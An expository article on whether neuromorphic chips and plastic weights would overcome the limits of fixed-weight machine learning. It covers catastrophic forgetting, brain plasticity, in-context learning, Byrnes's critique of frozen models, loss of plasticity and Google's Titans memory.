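# Neuromorphic Hardware, Neural Plasticity and the Limits of Fixed-Weight Machine Learning

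## The question and the terms it uses

Neuromorphic hardware consists of computer chips whose organisation imitates features of nervous systems. Some place memory beside the circuits that compute with it, and many run spiking neural networks, whose units communicate by discrete pulses, much as nerve cells do. Carver Mead proposed one of the first applications of the idea in the late 1980s. Neural plasticity is the capacity of connections between nerve cells to change with activity, and neuroscientists widely consider it a basis of learning and memory. The connections in most deployed machine-learning systems stop changing when training ends, while a brain's keep changing throughout life. Some researchers hope that chips built more like brains will remove this difference. Whether they would, and whether machines that kept learning would be harder to predict and constrain, depends on several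 separate claims about machines, brains and chips.

### Weights, activations, training and use

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, an adjustable number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. For example, a simple mail filter might have two input units and one output unit. The first input is 1 if a message has an attachment, the second is 1 if the sender is unknown, and each is 0 otherwise. To get a suspicion score, the network multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. If the weights start at 0.2 for the attachment and 0.4 for the unknown sender, a message with both scores 0.6. The inputs and the score are activations, values that exist only while the network processes this message. Processing the next message replaces them but does not change the weights.

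Training changes the weights. If the stranger's message was a fraud, the right score was 1, and the network fell short by 0.4. A simple training rule adds half the error to the weight of each active input, which brings the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, and the same message now scores 1. Large networks have many layers of units and up to about a trillion weights, so their developers use backpropagation, which passes the error backwards through the layers to work out how much each weight should change. After training, the developers store the weights and put the network to use. In *The brain as a blueprint*, a survey of brain-inspired approaches to AI, Etter (2025) describes the two phases as entirely separate, with weights that stay fixed during use. Such a network is a fixed-weight system. It can still adapt to information in its current input, which researchers call in-context learning. An assistant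 that seems to remember a user is usually reading notes from a separate database.

Developers have good reasons to freeze the weights. If every conversation updated a model, malicious users could easily teach it racism, and well-meaning ones would probably make it forget its original training eventually, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. Updating the model between releases is also difficult. Training only on new data damages what the network has already learned, and training on old and new data together often gives unsatisfactory results. Practitioners therefore tend to retrain the whole network from scratch at intervals, despite the cost, as van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) note in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*.

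### Catastrophic forgetting and the stability-plasticity dilemma

The two-weight mail filter is enough to show how new training can damage earlier learning. Its weights are 0.4 for an attachment and 0.6 for an unknown sender. It then trains only on harmless attachments from known senders, for which the right score is 0. Only the attachment input is active, so training lowers that weight to 0. The harmless messages now score correctly, but the score for the stranger's fraud has dropped from 1 back to 0.6. The network could have learned to score both correctly, because weights of 0 and 1 do so, and training that alternates between the two kinds of message reaches those weights.

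Deep networks behave the same way on a larger scale. Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of old abilities when a network trains on something new. Van de Ven and colleagues stress that limited capacity does not explain it, since the same network can learn both tasks when the training interleaves them. In 1986 Hinton and colleagues guessed that the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. But experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 found drastic forgetting after only a little new training. McCloskey and Cohen called it "catastrophic" because people forget so much less severely. *Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem* (2026) attributes the effect to tasks sharing weights. Giving each task its own weights would prevent interference, but then one task could not help with another through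 shared weights.

Continual learning means learning from a stream of experience while keeping what was learned before. A system that does this must be plastic enough to learn new things and stable enough to keep old ones, and both demands fall on the same weights. Researchers call this trade-off the stability-plasticity dilemma and usually credit it to Stephen Grossberg's work of 1982. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, treat forgetting as one end of a continuum. At the other end is entrenchment, where early learning blocks later learning. People likewise process words they acquired early in life faster and more accurately than words they acquired later. In simulated networks whose units squash their output into the range from 0 to 1, training changes the weights most when a unit's output is near 0.5 and hardly at all when it is near 0 or 1. Early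 learning drives the outputs towards 0 or 1, so later errors barely change the weights. When Mermillod and colleagues added a small constant to the training formula so that the changes never shrank to nothing, the advantage of early items disappeared.

Researchers now use the term loss of plasticity for a network's declining ability to learn new things after long training. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) treats it as the counterpart of catastrophic forgetting and warns against confusing stability with immutability. Freezing a network's weights preserves its old abilities, but the network can then neither correct them nor learn new ones.

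### How brains change

Brains face the dilemma too but handle it differently. *Stochastic consolidation of lifelong memory* points out that a person's chance of recalling a memory falls gradually with the memory's age and stays above zero for decades. Neuroscientists use "plasticity" to refer to a set of overlapping processes, only some of which last. "Short-term" and "long-term" refer to duration, "timing-dependent" and "neuromodulated" to what triggers a lasting change, and "structural" to a change in the physical form of the connections. Homeostatic plasticity and metaplasticity mostly regulate the other processes.

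Short-term plasticity is a brief change in a synapse, the junction between two neurons. In *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales*, Zenke and Gerstner write that four pulses in rapid succession alter a synapse for a few hundred milliseconds. They doubt that such a brief change helps store memories and think it more likely to adjust how strongly signals get through. Other accounts also count changes that last for minutes as short-term plasticity.

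Long-term plasticity can also begin within seconds, but its effects last for hours or more and, according to Zenke and Gerstner, can last a lifetime. Under suitable conditions, a further process consolidates these effects after about an hour. Much of long-term plasticity follows a pattern that the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed, in which the connection between two neurons strengthens when they are repeatedly active together. Hebb's idea is a local learning rule, meaning that it changes a connection using only signals available at that connection.

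In timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens if the order is reversed. Experimenters typically pair pulses from the two neurons about 60 times, once a second, and the synapse then keeps changing for about ten minutes, as Yger and Gilson (2015) describe in *Models of Metaplasticity*. In some experiments, however, when the pairings came faster than 20 a second, the synapse strengthened regardless of which neuron fired first. The rule also works over milliseconds, while most behaviour unfolds over seconds. *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology* describes a possible answer to this mismatch, a slower process in the hippocampus, a brain region that helps to form new memories. There, one prolonged electrical event in a neuron strengthens any input that was active within several seconds of it, and a single trial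 can be enough to make the neuron respond to a particular place.

In neuromodulated plasticity, whether a synapse changes strength depends on what follows the activity of its two neurons. When both neurons are active together, they leave a temporary flag at the synapse. The flag becomes a change in strength only if a third signal, such as a release of dopamine that marks a reward or a surprise, arrives before the flag fades. Once made, the change can last, as in other long-term plasticity. Theorists call this a three-factor rule because it combines the activity of both neurons with the third signal. The idea goes back to the 1960s, but the first direct evidence for flags that last for seconds is recent. *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments that found such evidence in three brain regions.

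Hebb's rule on its own is unstable, since stronger synapses cause more joint activity, which strengthens the synapses further. Homeostatic plasticity counteracts this. When experimenters change the chemistry around cultured neurons that normally fire five times a second, the firing rate shifts, then returns to normal within about 24 hours as the neurons scale all their incoming synapses by a common factor. This may be too slow to prevent the instability, though. Zenke and Gerstner argue that faster mechanisms must also exist, because the simulations they discuss become unstable unless something limits synaptic strengthening within seconds to minutes.

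Metaplasticity is a change in how easily a synapse changes. In slices of hippocampus, weak stimulation reduces how much a later strong stimulus strengthens synapses. Yger and Gilson report that this effect lasts more than an hour.

Structural plasticity is the growth and loss of the connections themselves. Most excitatory synapses sit on spines, tiny protrusions from a neuron's branches, and researchers can track single spines in living mice under a microscope. Of the first two studies of adult mice, one found 60% of spines still in place after eight days, and the other found 96% after thirty. Runge, Cardoso and de Chevigny (2020), in *Dendritic Spine Plasticity*, attribute much of the difference to inflammation in the first study, which opened the skull, while the second only thinned it. The consensus now is that most adult spines are stable over the long term. Learning adds new spines,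 about 5% of the total within a day or two, but nearly all of these disappear again. One estimate puts the new spines that survive at 0.04% of all spines, which could still be around two million in a mouse's cortex.

It is less clear how this adds up to a memory. *Synaptic plasticity* (2008), a widely used review, calls change at synapses "a major mechanism" by which experience alters brain function, but it need not be the only one. Neurons also adjust how readily they fire and can switch the chemical they release. *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus* still lists as a basic open question how memory stays stable when the connections thought to hold it are unstable. *Bio-inspired, task-free continual learning through activity regularization* describes two proposed solutions to the dilemma, and both could be at work. A fast-changing hippocampus may pass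 what it learns to a slower-changing neocortex, and metaplasticity may protect the synapses that matter most for old skills while leaving others free to change.

### Plastic, neuromorphic, brain-like

People discussing brain-inspired machines often conflate three properties. A system may have plastic weights, which change while it is in use. It may be neuromorphic, which is a property of its hardware. It may also be brain-like in cognition, meaning that it reasons, remembers and makes mistakes much as a person does.

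Plastic weights and neuromorphic chips do not require each other. Google's Titans architecture runs on conventional processors and pairs a large frozen model with a small memory module that updates its own weights whenever the input is surprising. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) gives IBM's TrueNorth as an example of a neuromorphic chip that runs weights engineers trained on standard hardware and then transferred. *FireFly-P* (2026), which presents an adaptive controller for robots, criticizes existing neuromorphic hardware for its limited support for plasticity.

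Neither property makes a system think like a brain. A network's weights are fully plastic during training, yet catastrophic forgetting is one of the clearest ways it differs from a person. Etter finds it remarkable that today's networks reproduce advanced aspects of human cognition even though they leave out most of the brain's complexity.

### The argument in steps

With the terms separated, the case for neuromorphic chips can be set out as five premises and two conclusions.

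Premise 1: Today's machine-learning systems have fixed weights while in use.

Premise 2: Brains adapt lastingly because their synapses change.

Premise 3: Fixed weights cause important limits.

Premise 4: Nothing on ordinary hardware makes up for those limits.

Premise 5: Neuromorphic chips supply the missing plasticity.

First conclusion: Such chips would change what machines can learn.

Second conclusion: Such chips would also change how far people can predict and constrain what machines have learned to do.

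A system adapts "lastingly", in the sense of premise 2, if experience changes its behaviour and the change persists after the experience and its immediate context are gone. In support of premise 3, *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* contrasts animals, which learn selectively and keep stable functions intact, with language models, which depend on costly retraining. Commentators disagree about how much this matters. Transformer quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who calls the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks language models would transform the world without it.

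Premise 4 connects the complaint about fixed weights to the case for new chips. If software on ordinary processors could remove the limits, neuromorphic hardware might still save energy, but machines would not need it to learn. Premise 5 concerns on-chip learning, in which the chip that runs the network also computes and stores the changes to its weights. Its advocates state it cautiously. *CLANE* (2026), which applies such learning to recognising actions in video, calls the hardware "a natural candidate" for continual learning because it can make local and sparse weight updates at low power, and Etter writes that it could "potentially" overcome the limits of current systems.

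The second conclusion also requires that continued learning make a system's behaviour unpredictable. The concern is drift, a gradual change in behaviour caused by continued learning. At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi argued that a model that learns after release mixes training with testing, which machine learning students are taught never to do, so the safety tests it passed earlier may no longer be valid. Her argument applies to any system whose weights keep changing, whatever chip it runs on.

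## What a system with fixed weights can learn

Premise 3 is that fixed weights cause important limits. A network with frozen weights can still learn by carrying out a learning procedure in its activations. The premise therefore depends on how much a network can learn this way and how long that learning can last.

### Learning rules stored in fixed weights

In *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, Cotter and Conwell (1990) proved the basic result that recurrent networks with fixed weights can approximate the algorithms that ordinary networks use to change their weights. They concluded that a system can show learning behaviour without any change in its synaptic weights. A recurrent network has connections that form loops, so its activity at one moment feeds into its activity at the next.

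The method is to store the adjustable weights as signals. The mail filter of the previous section started with weights of 0.2 and 0.4, and its training rule added half the error to the weight of each active input. Suppose 0.2 and 0.4 are instead activations circulating in two loops. Fixed connections multiply each circulating value by its input, compare the total with the right score once it arrives, and add half the error to each loop whose input is active. The values become 0.4 and 0.6, as before, and the filter now scores the fraud correctly. The fixed weights implement the training rule, while the loops store what the filter has learned about fraud. *Universal Approximation by Phase Series and Fixed-Weight Networks* (Cotter and Conwell, 1993) likewise treats variable weights as inputs to a network rather than parts of it.

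The theorem shows that a suitable network exists but not how to build one, and the network is usually larger than the one it replaces. *Computing by Means of Physics-Based Optical Neural Networks* (Younger and Redd, 2010) describes an example in hardware whose weights are grey levels in a medium that dims laser beams. Changing the grey levels takes milliseconds while the computation takes nanoseconds, so Younger and Redd moved the learning into the light signals. One of their networks used 29 neurons and 100 fixed connections to learn what a conventional network stores in a single weight, and it needed about 13 steps. A more compact design with 56 connections did roughly the work of three such networks. It could learn any of 14 simple logical functions about as fast as ordinary backpropagation.

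Younger and Redd assembled their networks partly by hand, but Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001), in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, used training to find the learning procedure. They trained an LSTM, a recurrent network with built-in memory cells, on long runs of examples, each run from a different mathematical function. At every step the network received a new input and the correct answer to the previous one, and had to predict the current answer. Because the function kept changing, training could reduce the error only by making the network better at working out an unfamiliar function from its examples. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. After 25,000 passes through 128 quadratic functions, a network with 5,373 frozen weights could approximate a new quadratic function from about 35 examples. Simpler recurrent networks failed even on logical functions.

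Hochreiter and colleagues reset the network's activity after each run, which erased whatever it had learned about that function. *Fixed-weight on-line learning* (Younger, Conwell and Cotter, 1999) compares the signal loops to short-term memory and a conventional network's weights to long-term memory. The comparison fits because a fixed-weight network retains what it learns only while its activity continues.

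### One step of learning inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer of a transformer uses an operation called attention, which lets every token draw information from earlier ones. The context window is the text that the model can take into account at once. In-context learning draws on the text in this window, and *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans* (2024) attributes this learning to the network's activations.

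A small case shows how attention can do this. The context pairs input 1 with output 2 and input 2 with output 4, and the model must predict the output for input 3.

A conventional learner would fit a weight *w* so that *w* times the input gives the output. It would start from *w* = 0 and measure its error by half the sum of the squared differences:

L(*w*) = ½[(1*w* − 2)² + (2*w* − 4)²]

At *w* = 0 the slope of this error is (0 − 2) × 1 + (0 − 4) × 2 = −10. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves the weight against the slope. With a step size of 0.2, the new weight is 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the prediction for input 3 is 2 × 3 = 6.

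Linear attention, a simplified form of the attention operation in transformers, also gives 6, but without computing *w*. It multiplies the new input, 3, by each of the earlier inputs, 1 and 2, to get 3 and 6. It then uses these products to weight the earlier outputs, 2 and 4, and adds the results, which gives 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30. Finally, it multiplies this sum by 0.2, a constant stored in its fixed weights, to get 6.

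The two methods agree because both compute 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) × 3, but in a different order. Gradient descent combines the examples into a weight and then multiplies it by the new input, while attention multiplies the new input by each example's input before adding up the results. If the examples change to (1, 3) and (2, 6), the same attention layer predicts 9, so it has learned to triple instead of double without any change to its weights. The constant 0.2 suits some inputs better than others. For the examples (1, 2) and (3, 6), one step of that size overshoots the correct weight of 2 and gives 4.

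Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved the general version, in which a single layer of linear attention reproduces one step of gradient descent. To check whether training finds this solution, they trained one such layer on randomly generated problems, each with ten examples and ten input values, and never repeated a problem. The trained layer performed identically to one step of gradient descent with a well-chosen step size. Stacks of several layers matched several steps and could outperform plain gradient descent.

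It is less certain that large language models work this way. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) notes that the proofs rely on linear problems and specially constructed weights, and that practical transformers use a different form of attention. Von Oswald and colleagues expected to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. Later theoretical work covers a fuller transformer block and shows that attention can have the same effect as temporarily changing the weights of the layer after it.

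### Notes, retrieval and memory files

A model loses what it learned in context when the context is cleared. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about 300 pages, and some windows now exceed a million tokens, but a new conversation starts without the earlier text. Developers therefore store text outside the model and add it to the context when needed.

Suppose a user tells an assistant to write dates with the day first. The surrounding software saves this as a line in a file. A week later, it inserts the line at the start of a new conversation, and the assistant writes the day first. The assistant's weights have not changed, but experience has changed its behaviour, and the change has outlasted the original conversation. This is lasting adaptation in the sense of premise 2, if "the system" includes the file as well as the network.

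Several methods work on this principle. In retrieval, the software searches a large collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds only those to the context window. Memory features condense past conversations into a profile of the user. Coding agents load a file of project instructions at the start of every session. When a long task fills the window, the software replaces earlier steps with a summary of the main decisions and unfinished work. Developers have also trained models to manage their own context by working on a subtask separately and keeping only a summary of the result. In one system, this cut the active context to about a tenth.

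People who cannot form new memories manage in a similar way, with diaries and whiteboards. The method works well for facts and instructions, but less well when the search misses the right passage or a summary drops a detail that later matters. The model must also interpret the notes afresh each time, and the main disagreement about fixed weights starts with this requirement.

### Tasks that seemed to need plasticity

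Some psychologists and neuroscientists have used language models to investigate whether learning that seems to require synaptic changes actually does. The preprint *Computation or Weight Adaptation* uses statistical learning tasks, in which a learner has to find regularities in seemingly arbitrary word sequences. Researchers have mostly assumed that such learning requires neural plasticity. In the preprint, large language models learn the structure of these sequences without any change to their weights, even though that structure differs from the natural language they were trained on. The preprint concludes that a sufficiently trained system can adapt to new tasks through computation alone.

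The result weakens the common inference that if someone learned the pattern, their synapses must have changed. It does not show how people learn the pattern, because two systems can reach the same performance by different means. The models also start with weights shaped by an enormous amount of earlier training. They keep the new regularities only while the sequences remain in context, so the experiment does not reproduce what happens when a person recognises the pattern a month later.

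Related work compares how models and people learn as well as whether they succeed. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) tests two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, on classic artificial-language experiments to find where their pattern learning resembles that of people and where it differs. *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* examines how six models' internal representations of items change when the models learn in context that the items go together. Moderately similar items became more distinct from each other, as a hypothesis about plasticity in the brain predicts, even though the models' weights stayed fixed.

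The brain may use both methods. *Adaptive behavior with stable synapses* (Capone and Falorsi, 2026) cites recent findings that animals and people may adjust very rapidly to an error or an instruction by reconfiguring the activity of their networks, without changing synapses. If so, the word "lastingly" in premise 2 is necessary, because synaptic change would matter most for what remains after the activity has died away.

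### Byrnes's case against frozen models

The experiments so far involve small or brief tasks. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2026 that a frozen model cannot reproduce what a real learning algorithm achieves over millions of updates. He does not infer from this that language models are stupid or that they cannot lead to superintelligence.

Byrnes's examples of real learning are AlphaZero, which mastered board games by playing against itself; a network that learned Atari video games from their scores; and the human brain. All of them change their weights permanently and build new knowledge on top of old, including things nobody has shown them. Byrnes thinks the usual discussion of continual learning misses this because it treats the problem as losing track of information. He writes that no collection of notes would let a 15-year-old skip the twenty years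 it takes to become a world expert.

Byrnes supports the claim with three thought experiments. One builds on the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, uses for future AI. If human geniuses were sealed in a data centre for a century, they would develop whole new sciences. Byrnes believes that frozen language models with very long context windows would produce nothing comparable. He accepts that they might if the work lasted only a minute, and he cites von Oswald and colleagues for the point that in-context learning can imitate a few weight updates.

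In another, a model is given the textbook of a scientific field wildly different from anything in its training data, placed in its context window. Byrnes expects that the model could not criticise the field or build on it. In the discussion that followed, he proposed a version that someone could run. Developers would train a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then give it linear algebra textbooks and difficult questions. To understand eigenvectors, the model would first need to understand matrix multiplication, and before that, matrices. But a transformer produces each token in one pass through its layers, and within a pass information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Byrnes argues that the model cannot understand an idea if doing so takes more successive steps than it has layers, and that the textbook would be just as unintelligible on the next pass because the weights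 are the same. Nobody had carried out the experiment when he proposed it.

In the third thought experiment, a transformer learns to imitate an Atari-playing network by training on the complete record of that network improving from random play over a million iterations. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it continue from where the record ends. The original network would keep improving over the next ten million moves and might find strategies that appear nowhere in the record. Byrnes says the transformer would not. An ideal learner that could consider every possible program would discover the original learning algorithm and keep running it, but training a transformer searches only the computations a transformer can perform. He argues that, in practice, the only way to find out what millions of updates lead to is to perform them.

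Byrnes accepts the principle behind Cotter and Conwell's theorem, so the theorem does not settle this question. He grants that a recurrent network with a billion numbers in its internal state could imitate a billion changing weights, but he doubts that any training process would find such a network and expects it to need many orders of magnitude more computing resources to run. Younger and Redd's optical networks give some support to his concern about overhead, though their compact design also shows that the overhead depends heavily on engineering.

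### Replies and the evidence from algorithm distillation

Commenters on Byrnes's argument pointed out that a language model can compute over many passes. Each token it writes is fed back into the first layer, so a conclusion from the top layer can inform the whole of the next pass. A model could write itself an explanation of matrices, and the stored activations from reading it would work much like updated weights. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, could favour models that write notes they can use later. Byrnes answered that such notes are just more textbook material. If a student could send her finished notes back to her earlier self, they would save little time, because the earlier self would still need weeks to learn the concepts. His critic replied that a model could try many explanations and keep the ones that work for it, a process that might be messy and slow, as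 the human discovery of linear algebra was.

One commenter added that written tokens carry far less information than the activations that produced them. Still, Byrnes's claim that every pass begins from nothing seems too strong, since a good summary can turn a long chain of reasoning into a single usable step. How much a model can build up this way is an empirical question that can't be settled by the thought experiments.

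Another commenter thought Byrnes had found a limit of transformers and wrongly attributed it to imitation. However it was trained, a transformer can perform only about as many successive learning steps per pass as it has layers, whereas a recurrent network has no such limit. One reader trained a small LSTM to imitate 50 steps of a standard method for choosing among slot machines, and reported that it kept learning up to step 100. This goes beyond the training data, but the skill is very simple.

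The most relevant experiments come from algorithm distillation, a method that Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. They first ran conventional reinforcement learning on many separate tasks and saved the full history of each run, from the first unskilled attempts to the later skilled ones. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action from a stretch of history covering many attempts. Because performance improved over each history, the transformer had to model that improvement, as well as skilled play, to predict actions accurately. Finally, they froze the transformer's weights and gave it new tasks.

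In one task, an agent has 20 moves to find an invisible goal in a room of 81 squares, using only reward to work out its location. Over repeated attempts, the frozen transformer improved by trial and error and needed less experience than the algorithm it had learned from. Laskin and colleagues also tested it on a choice among ten slot machines. The odd-numbered machines paid out 95% of the time in training, and the transformer still adapted when the even-numbered ones did so in the test. A second transformer, trained only on expert play, did poorly, so training on histories of improvement evidently mattered.

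Byrnes considers this evidence misleading. Laskin and colleagues let the source algorithms train until they reached the best possible policy, so the transformer's training data already included excellent play on similar tasks. The transformer did more than copy, since the goal's location changes and the slot machines' odds are reversed. But it needed only a search strategy that the source algorithms had already used.

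Later work has not closed the gap. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024), which builds on the method, notes that it requires training thousands of reinforcement learning algorithms to collect enough histories. The in-context ability is also unstable and can fade as training continues. One commenter cited a later study in which a student seemed to surpass its teacher. Byrnes compared that result to watching a friend take an hour to beat a video game, then using the friend's strategy to win in five minutes. The viewer has learned how to win that game, which is different from learning how to learn. He suggested cutting off the teacher's record well before it peaks and checking whether the student improves past that point. The same test would suit Laskin and colleagues' transformer. The commenter conceded misreading the study's graph, but also cited OmniRL, an agent trained on randomly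 generated decision problems. By the commenter's account, OmniRL adapts to unfamiliar tasks but does not beat good agents trained directly on them. There is better evidence that learned procedures transfer. A recurrent network that had learned how to learn from handwritten digits could also learn to recognise clothing. None of these cases involves building new knowledge on earlier knowledge over millions of steps.

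### Which failures come from fixed weights

The achievements of language models make a broad version of premise 3 hard to maintain. In 2025 an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the problems are new every year. Researchers also increasingly report that models help with cutting-edge work in mathematics and physics. The models presumably had fixed weights while they worked, as deployed models generally do.

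A system with frozen weights can therefore solve hard problems that it has not met before. It is less clear how much the results count against Byrnes. A new proof can rely on concepts that the model acquired in training, and a problem that fits within one long session does not require the model to retain anything afterwards. Solving a set problem also does not test whether a model can come up with useful new conceptual frameworks. Byrnes wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models, for all their achievements, had not done so.

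Long practical jobs have been harder. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

Many of those failures may not be due to fixed weights, because developers may be able to remove them by training agents better before release, while keeping the weights fixed during use. The index also consists of separate projects, so it provides little evidence of whether an agent would do better on a client's tenth job because it had done the first nine.

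Tracing a failure to fixed weights requires comparing how the model performs with the missing information in its context and how it performs after training on the same material. If the model succeeds with the material in context, it lacked information, and retrieval or a better note would help. If it fails with the material in context but succeeds after training, the fixed weights are a likely cause. If it fails even after training, the cause lies elsewhere. Byrnes's linear algebra experiment would be a test of this kind if it also included a model trained on the textbooks.

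A model does not know last week's news because its weights are fixed, but a search usually solves this problem. Dwarkesh Patel's complaint that an AI worker is always on its first day is harder to dismiss. An experienced employee knows how an organisation actually gets things done, and much of that knowledge is not in any document that software could retrieve. Byrnes likewise points to large private codebases, where models struggle with many interlocking details that appear nowhere on the internet. Training seems likely to help more than notes in both cases, though neither Patel nor Byrnes offers a comparison of the two that would prove it.

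In recent tests of learning across many stages, researchers recast standard language-model benchmarks as sequences of tasks and ran several methods under one protocol. Methods that revised the model's prompt and left its weights alone fitted each new stage quickly but did worse on future tasks. Compressing the context saved computation but did little to improve the ability to learn new tasks. Online reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, adapted best when facts changed, so some of the trouble with prompts probably comes from leaving the weights fixed. However, it was sensitive to errors in the reward. Other methods of updating the weights retained knowledge well but had difficulty replacing outdated facts.

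## Changing weights during use on ordinary hardware

Premise 4 is that nothing on ordinary hardware makes up for the limits of fixed weights. Taken literally, this is hard to defend. Ordinary processors computed every weight change that produced today's models, and they could keep changing the weights after release. The premise therefore holds only if some obstacle makes such changes useless or impractical, and it supports the case for neuromorphic chips only if that obstacle lies in the hardware.

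### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Continued training is the obvious way to keep a model learning, but it causes catastrophic forgetting and, over long periods, can also cause loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, demonstrated the second problem with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Pairing its 1,000 classes gives half a million possible tasks, such as telling cats from houses. They trained a network on one pair, tested it on new pictures of the same two classes, and then moved on to the next pair. Because the tasks do not get harder and each test covers only the latest pair, a falling score means that the network is getting worse at learning, not that it is forgetting earlier pairs.

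The networks classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, which can only add up weighted inputs, and some did worse. Dohare and colleagues found this pattern across many network designs and training settings.

In another experiment, a network began with five classes of pictures and received five more at a time, while it continued to train on the old ones. Until about 40 classes, its earlier training gave it an advantage over a new network trained on the same classes. By 100 classes, its accuracy was 5% lower than a new network's. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk by reinforcement learning. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, although nothing in its surroundings had changed. After 20 million steps, it failed every attempt.

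In these networks, many units had become dormant, meaning almost never active, and the rest had become less diverse. The weights had also tended to grow. A dormant unit contributes little to the output, so backpropagation changes its weights very little, and it tends to stay dormant. The saturated units in Mermillod and colleagues' simulations got stuck in a similar way.

The remedy that worked best, continual backpropagation, is ordinary training with one extra step. The algorithm keeps a running score of each unit's contribution, based on its activity and the strength of its outgoing connections. Occasionally, it gives one of the lowest-scoring units new random weights, like those assigned at the start of training. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) notes that several updates usually pass between replacements. With this change,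 the picture-sorting network no longer fell behind one trained from scratch. A simpler method, L2 regularisation, pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. It kept the ImageNet network improving for at least 5,000 tasks but left the robot's weights so small that the robot could not settle on a good way of walking.

These were small networks by current standards. Dohare and colleagues wrote that a systematic study of large language models was impossible at the time because a single training run cost millions of dollars. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) has since found the same decline in GPT-style models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, trained on text in several languages. The decline came later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than model size, so scale alone probably won't prevent it. The decline also appeared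 when the mix of languages stayed the same throughout training.

Some recent work tries to prevent the problem by changing how developers train the original model. Han, Bordt and colleagues studied weight decay in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), which they summarised in *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (July 2026). Like the closely related L2 regularisation, weight decay shrinks the weights during training. They trained language models with different amounts of it, then trained each model further on six sets of reasoning problems. The models with stronger decay in their original training learned more from the further training, and the usual setting of 0.1 may be too low for a model that must go on learning. The model that predicted text best after the original training was not always the best after the further training, so a developer who selects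 a model by its first score may choose a poorer learner.

One further round of training is a much easier test than 2,000 tasks, and Han and colleagues leave open whether the benefit extends to much larger models. Weight decay may also help less when developers apply it later. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) tracked a measure of deterioration in a model's output layer during further training on 100 million tokens of medical text. The measure was nearly identical with weight decay set to 0 and to 0.1.

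*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (Rosseau, Müller and Nowé, 2026) presents a different method, which encourages each layer to pass signals on without stretching or shrinking them much. This can also bring dormant units back into use. The method matched or beat earlier remedies on benchmarks designed to cause loss of plasticity. All these remedies change the training software, and none needs a new kind of chip.

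### How Titans stores surprising inputs

A developer can change one part of a model instead of retraining all of it. Google's *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) confines the changes to a small memory network, which learns to link keys with values. Fixed connections turn each token into a key and a value, both lists of numbers. The memory receives the key and should output the value, and its error is the squared difference between its output and that value. Behrouz and colleagues call the slope of this error the input's surprise, because it is large when the output is far from the right value.

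The memory's weights *M* then change according to two equations:

*S*ₜ = η*S*ₜ₋₁ − θ × (slope of the error)

*M*ₜ = (1 − α)*M*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ

Suppose the memory is a single weight that starts at 0, and a token arrives with key 1 and value 2. The memory outputs 0 × 1 = 0, so the error is (0 − 2)² = 4 and its slope is 2 × (0 − 2) × 1 = −4. If θ, the step size, is 0.25, the weight rises by 1. When the same pair arrives again, the memory outputs 1 and the slope is −2, so the new surprise adds 0.5. Familiar inputs therefore change the memory less than new ones.

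The term with η carries over part of the previous change. If η is 0.5, the first change of 1 adds another 0.5 at the second step, and the weight reaches 2 instead of 1.5. Behrouz and colleagues included this term because the moments after a surprising event are often worth remembering even if they aren't surprising themselves. The last setting, α, controls forgetting. At 0.1, each step removes a tenth of the old weight, and at 1 it removes all of it. The model sets all three values separately for each token, using connections learned in training.

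The model reads from the memory by feeding it a query, which leaves the memory's weights unchanged. The version that did best on long texts processes text in segments. It uses each new segment to look up related material in the memory, then places that material in front of the segment so that attention can use both. The model then uses the output of attention to update the memory before moving to the next segment.

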